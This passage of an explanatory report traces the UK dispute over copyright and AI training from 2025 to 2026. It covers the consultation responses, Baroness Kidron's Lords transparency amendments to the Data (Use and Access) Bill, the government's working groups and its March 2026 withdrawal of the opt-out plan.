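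Julia Willemyns and Pedro Serôdio of the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, also estimated that a licence-only regime would cost up to £182 billion over 20 years. *Permission to learn*, from the think tank Onward, predicted an "exodus" of AI companies under such rules, with little extra money for creators because developers would train elsewhere.

Publishers paid the consultancy Oliver & Ohlbaum for a rebuttal of the studies from Microsoft, CCIA and the Centre for British Progress. According to the News Media Association's *Big Tech ‘Fantasy Economics’ Fails To Demonstrate Weakening UK Copyright Law* (2026), the consultancy found that none of the three estimated losses to the creative industries. All three also left out the growing market for AI licences and treated copyright as the main obstacle to growth, ahead of energy, skills and computing capacity. The publishers had an obvious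 interest in this conclusion, but the failure to estimate losses is still serious, because a study that counts only the gains from an exception cannot show that the country as a whole would be better off.

### The protests and the responses

Opponents of the plan held their most visible protests on the last day of the consultation. More than 1,000 musicians, including Kate Bush and Damon Albarn, released *Is This What We Want?*, an album of recordings of empty studios and performance spaces. Its 12 track titles formed the sentence "The British Government Must Not Legalise Music Theft To Benefit AI Companies". Ed Newton-Rex, a composer who had resigned from Stability AI over its position on fair use, organised the album, according to IPWatchdog's *Respondents to UK AI Consultation Overwhelmingly Want AI Companies to License Copyrighted* (2025). The same day, national and regional newspapers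 printed matching front-page wraps for the Make It Fair campaign. Paul McCartney and Elton John had already criticised the plan in January.

The government received 11,520 responses, 10,110 through its online survey and 1,410 by email. It published two sets of results. The first, in the December 2025 *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress*, covered only the online survey. For the second, in the March 2026 report, officials also tried to record the preferences of people who had replied by email.

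| Option | Online survey only (December 2025) | Including emails (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 1: licences in all cases | 88% | 81% |
| 0: no change | 7% | 10% |
| 3: exception with opt-out | 3% | 3% |
| 2: exception without opt-out | 0.5% | Very few |

On either count, more than nine in ten respondents chose an option without a new exception. But anyone could respond, and most of those who did were creators or others in the creative industries, so the results do not measure public opinion. Over 3,000 responses repeated or built on template letters and survey answers that campaigners had circulated, and officials counted each one separately. Option 1 would still have won without them, with more than 70 per cent of the remaining responses even if every template response had backed it.

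The bigger distortion came from who chose to respond. Most respondents from the technology sector favoured option 2 or option 3, but there were far fewer of them. The figures therefore don't measure public opinion or establish which option would be best for the economy, but they do show that the government's compromise had failed to win over the creators whose control it was supposed to strengthen.

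Supporters of option 1 mainly wanted developers to disclose what they had trained on, so that rights holders could enforce existing copyright law. Many were content with the rights they already had, and few asked for tighter limits on the existing exceptions.

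## The transparency amendments of 2025 and the withdrawal of the opt-out plan

While the consultation was still open, members of the House of Lords began trying to amend the Data (Use and Access) Bill to make AI developers disclose what they train on. The government bill covered matters such as digital identity checks and a register of underground pipes and cables, and originally contained nothing about copyright. Baroness Kidron, a former film director who belongs to no party, led the campaign. She thought the law was already clear and rights holders only lacked the information to use it. "What you cannot see you cannot enforce", she told the House on 12 May 2025, according to Hansard, the official record of debates.

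Labour had been sympathetic in opposition. In January 2024, Kidron proposed a copyright amendment to an earlier bill, and Baroness Jones of Whitchurch said she hoped that bill would bring "long-overdue copyright protection". Kidron reminded her of this in June 2025, when Jones was the minister who had to resist Kidron's amendments (Hansard, *Data (Use and Access) Bill*, 2025).

### What the amendments required

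The Lords first backed Kidron's amendments on 28 January 2025, by 145 votes to 126, according to UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill* (2025). Most of her support came from Liberal Democrats and independent crossbenchers, but 22 Conservatives and four Labour peers joined them. Computing's *Lords Data Bill amendment challenge to government AI plans* reported that developers would have had to disclose the copyrighted material they had used for training. The government had a large majority in the Commons, where MPs replaced the amendments with a requirement for it to publish a report and an economic impact assessment within 12 months.

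Both Houses must agree on the text of a bill, so this one went back and forth between them, a process known as ping-pong. Over the next few weeks Kidron offered three more versions of her amendment, each requiring less of the government than the last.

The Lords passed the most detailed of the transparency amendments on 12 May by 272 to 125, according to Church in Parliament's *Votes* (2025). It would have required ministers to draft regulations within 12 months of the bill becoming law, according to UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill* papers. Developers would have had to publish information about their training data and give copyright owners a way to identify every work of theirs in it. They would also have had to disclose each crawler's name, its purpose and the company responsible for it. The regulations would have included financial penalties and could have set lighter rules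 for small firms. Viscount Camrose, who as minister had hoped the voluntary code would make legislation unnecessary, supported the amendment for the Conservatives.

The duty would have applied to any company whose AI service had a significant number of British users or was aimed at them, wherever it had trained the model. A photographer could therefore have found out that a Californian company had used her picture, but she still couldn't have sued under UK copyright law for copying that took place in California. Supporters expected disclosure to work mainly as a deterrent. The deputy chairman of the Telegraph Media Group told the House that those forced to declare their sources would know they faced court unless they negotiated licences. That is plausible for copying in Britain, but for copying in the United States it depends on how American courts apply fair use.

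On 14 May the Commons claimed financial privilege, its right to the last word on public spending, and rejected the amendment because it "would involve charges on public funds". Kidron returned on 19 May with a version that left the details to be worked out through the government's planned report, as she explained in Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill Debate* (2025). Ministers would have had six months after that report to draft regulations. Developers would still have had to tell copyright owners which of their works they had used and how they had obtained them, but the new version dropped the rules on crawlers, and its enforcement provisions were optional. The Lords passed this version, but the Commons rejected it on 22 May, again on grounds of cost.

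Kidron's next version dropped the regulations and would have given ministers three months from the report to state their view of the scale of copyright infringement in AI training and publish a draft transparency bill for committees of both Houses to examine. The Lords backed it on 2 June by 242 to 116, according to Decision Marketing's *Peers stand firm as data reforms ‘ping pong’ continues*. The Commons rejected it the next day by 317 to 185, as Beyond the Vote's *Motion to Disagree with the Lords in their Amendment 49F* (2025) recorded. MPs had previously cited public money, but their formal reasons this time were that the statement was unnecessary and a three-month deadline for draft legislation was inappropriate. On 4 June the Lords insisted on the amendment by 221 to 116, according to Hansard's *Commons Reason* (2025).

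### The government's objections

Ministers argued mainly that a disclosure duty would prejudge the consultation while officials were still reading the responses. One peer replied that whatever the copyright rules turned out to be, nobody could tell whether a developer had broken them without knowing what its model was trained on. This was a strong reply, particularly since the government's own opt-out plan had included transparency measures. Ministers could reasonably say they had not decided how detailed the disclosure should be, but the amendment of 19 May would have let them decide that after finishing their report.

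Lord Forsyth, a Conservative, asked on 11 June why the government would not at least take a power it could choose to use later. Jones answered that the government's existing powers were sufficient, but did not name them (Hansard, *Commons Amendments*, 2025).

The government also wanted to deal with AI and copyright as a whole, and said a data bill was the wrong place to start. Kidron pointed out that parliamentary clerks had accepted the amendments as within the bill's scope. By her account, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, had told MPs it would be unfair to favour one sector over another. She found it extraordinary that enforcing the law could be unfair to "the sector doing the stealing". Her wording implied that developers were breaking the law. Developers denied this, and British courts had not established it for models trained abroad.

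Opponents outside Parliament worried more about the effect on developers. Ayesha Bhatti of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, said the amendments would limit access to data and so defeat the purpose of the bill, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Lords amend DUAB to require transparency in relation to AI models*. Disclosure alone would not have stopped developers from using a work, but those that feared lawsuits might have used fewer works. Google had warned the government that "excessive transparency requirements" could hinder AI development. Kidron said that AI companies and experts at a five-hour meeting she hosted had described many technical ways to disclose training data, but agreed that developers lacked an incentive to use them.

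Lord Russell of Liverpool, a crossbencher, thought American pressure explained some of the government's caution. He quoted a speech in which Vice-President JD Vance said that America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. Jones denied that Britain's trade agreement with the United States included any side deal on the subject.

By June the argument was as much about the Lords' constitutional role as about copyright. Jones warned that the Lords risked destroying a bill that the government said was worth £10 billion to the economy and that created new offences for sexual deepfakes. Kidron replied that the Commons could save the bill by accepting her amendment or proposing its own, and promised to accept whatever MPs decided. Russell added that 14 bills that began in the Lords had gone through at least three rounds of ping-pong between the two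 Houses since 1997.

Distrust made the dispute harder to settle. Lord Knight of Weymouth, a Labour peer, did not think the bill would harm the creative industries, but said their trust in the government had "collapsed" because the consultation had preferred the wrong option (Hansard, *Data (Use and Access) Bill Debate*, 2025). Jones told the House that Kyle had come to regret naming a preferred option because it made the government appear to have taken a side too early.

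### The settlement of June 2025

The bill passed without a disclosure duty. On 2 June Jones had offered to publish the impact assessment and the report within nine months instead of 12, and to make a progress statement to Parliament if they were not ready within six months. The report would also cover models trained abroad and ways of enforcing the rules, including through a regulator. The government wrote these promises into the bill, and the Lords accepted them on 11 June.

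Lord Berkeley of Knighton, a composer, made one last attempt that day. He proposed adding a disclosure duty to the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act itself, which rights holders enforce through their own lawsuits, so that the government could not object to the cost of a regulator. Developers would have had to identify the works they used, except those they had licensed. A company that did not want to publish its sources would have had a reason to license them. But Jones told peers that the government's position would not change if the bill came back again, and the Conservative front bench opposed prolonging the dispute. Berkeley withdrew his amendment without a vote.

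The bill became the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 on 19 June. Section 135 required the economic impact assessment, which had to cover each of the consultation's four options and their effects on copyright owners and AI developers, including small ones. Section 136 required the report, with proposals on technical standards, access to data, disclosure, licensing and enforcement. Section 137 required the progress statement. None of these sections obliged the government to legislate, but Jones assured the House that the report would contain proposals to protect copyright holders through "transparency, enforcement and remuneration".

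### The renewed talks

On 16 July 2025 the government reconvened AI developers and rights holders at a meeting chaired by Kyle and the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy. OpenAI, Meta and Amazon attended, as did Sony Music, The Guardian and the Publishers Association. The government's press release, *Creative and AI sectors kick-off next steps in finding solutions*, announced "expert working groups" to find practical solutions. In Pinsent Masons' *AI and copyright working groups established in the UK*, the firm's Gill Dennis, who had doubted that the 2023 talks could find a middle ground, warned against another impasse.

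The technical groups took longer to set up than the announcement suggested. Two more ministerial meetings followed, on 23 July and 16 September. On 17 September, Kanishka Narayan, a technology minister, still described the groups as something the government had "committed to establishing" (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright*, 2025). They first met in late November, and all four had held a session by the time the government published their terms of reference on 15 December.

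Each group had its own subject, set out in the UK government's *Copyright and AI technical working group* (2025):

- **Wider protections for creators** (24 November) covered digital replicas of a person's face or voice, possible new personality rights, and labels on AI-generated material.
- **Control and technical standards** (25 November) examined which tools let rights holders control the use of their works, and whether developers would adopt them without legislation.
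- **Information and transparency** (2 December) considered what a legal duty might include, such as summaries of training data or details of crawlers, and whether it should vary with the type of company.
- **Licensing** (4 December) looked at how well the present system worked, especially for smaller creators.

Several organisations from the 2023 group took part again, including OpenAI, Getty Images and the BBC. The government also brought in a wider range of groups, including trade unions such as Equity and the Musicians' Union, and societies representing authors, photographers and visual artists. The attendance lists showed which organisations were at each meeting. This partly addressed the complaint that in 2023 nobody could tell who spoke for whom.

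The larger difference was that in 2023 the members had to agree on a code, and the talks failed when they couldn't. In 2025 the government asked them only for advice and ministers kept the decisions, so the talks could continue despite disagreement, though nobody had much reason to compromise. The IPO's chief executive chaired the licensing session, but senior officials from the science and culture departments ran the others.

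The groups did not produce a settlement. In the progress statement, also published on 15 December, the UK government said their work would inform its report. That report, published three months later, drew on their discussions but found "no consensus" on how to achieve the government's aims. A separate group for parliamentarians met in October and November. It had begun badly in June, when the chairs of the Commons culture and science committees learned of it from an email early on a Saturday morning, according to Russell.

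### The decision of March 2026

On 18 March 2026 the UK Government announced that a broad exception with an opt-out was "no longer the government's preferred way forward". Ministers had already been moving away from the idea. In May 2025 one peer thanked Kyle for letting it be known through the press that he no longer preferred the opt-out, and in June Jones spoke of an "open mind". The March 2026 report did not rule out another kind of exception.

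The government withdrew the opt-out plan partly because the creative industries and some in the AI and research sectors opposed it. It also wanted to see how events elsewhere turned out. Litigation had increased, particularly in the United States, and the EU and some American states had introduced transparency rules whose effects were not yet clear.

The second reason was the lack of evidence. The Act had required an economic impact assessment so that ministers could compare the options, but the government concluded that the evidence was "limited and uncertain". It did not know how far a change in the law would attract investment in AI development, or how much the country would gain from it. It was also unsure how copyright affected British businesses' use of AI, especially as AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, became more common. It could not predict how a broad exception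 would affect the market for licences, since most training would probably take place in whichever countries had the most permissive rules.

This uncertainty counts against the exception, whose supporters had promised large gains, but it is a weaker reason for delaying transparency. The government complained that the market was hard to assess because little information about licensing deals was public. Disclosure of the material developers had used would have shown how much of it they had licensed, though not the prices they paid.

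The government's own proposals were modest:

- **Transparency:** It would work with industry and experts on best practice for disclosing training material, and watch how other countries' rules worked. This might inform legislation later.
- **Licensing:** It would not intervene in the market for now. It would look for ways to improve access to valuable datasets, including through a planned Creative Content Exchange.
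- **Technical standards:** It would encourage the use of tools developed by the market and keep the need for regulation under review.

The government would consider an enforcement role for a regulator only if it legislated on transparency or other measures. The report's firmest proposal was to remove the special copyright protection, in place since 1988, for works that a computer generates without a human author.

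Jones had said the report would contain proposals to put transparency in place, but it offered voluntary guidance that nobody had yet written. This largely matched Kidron's prediction that the government's approach would take years to deliver anything.

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee went much further in its own report that month, calling for a "licensing-first" regime with mandatory transparency and asking the government to rule out a commercial mining exception with an opt-out. The committee said that weakening copyright to attract AI investment would be "a very poor bet". It noted that the creative industries had contributed £124 billion to the economy in 2023 and employed 2.4 million people, while the AI sector contributed £12 billion in 2024 and employed 86,000. The comparison shows how much the country stands to lose, but the AI figures leave out what other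 businesses might gain from using AI companies' products.

TechUK, by contrast, objected that developers still could not train on copyright material without permission. Its deputy chief executive, Antony Walker, said this would push the work to the United States. Much of that work was already done there, so the government's decision was more likely to keep training abroad than to drive it out of the UK.

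### Events since the decision

In March, the government promised to review how creators could control their works online, including technical standards and best practice on transparency. It also planned a consultation on digital replicas for the summer of 2026, and a taskforce on labelling AI-generated content that would publish an interim report in the autumn.

Campaigners kept pressing for a legal duty. *Protect creators' rights*, Edward Phelan's petition on Parliament's website, asked the government to make developers disclose the works they train on in enough detail for creators to identify their own. By August it had passed the 10,000 signatures needed for a reply. The government answered on 27 August that it was still considering a statutory duty as part of its review. It wanted to know what information would be useful to creators and what developers could reasonably provide, much the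 same questions it had given the transparency group the previous December. The amendment the Lords passed on 19 May 2025 would have required ministers to lay draft regulations before Parliament by 18 September 2026.

The reply came from the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, which resulted from a government reorganisation that left some confusion about who was in charge. On 13 October Dame Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons committee on culture and media, wrote to Ian Murray, the minister for creative industries. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), she asked which minister and department were now responsible for AI and copyright. She also asked when the government would begin the consultation on digital replicas, which had already missed its summer deadline, what progress it had made on the labelling taskforce, and when it would publish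 the review of creators' control. She requested a reply by 30 October.
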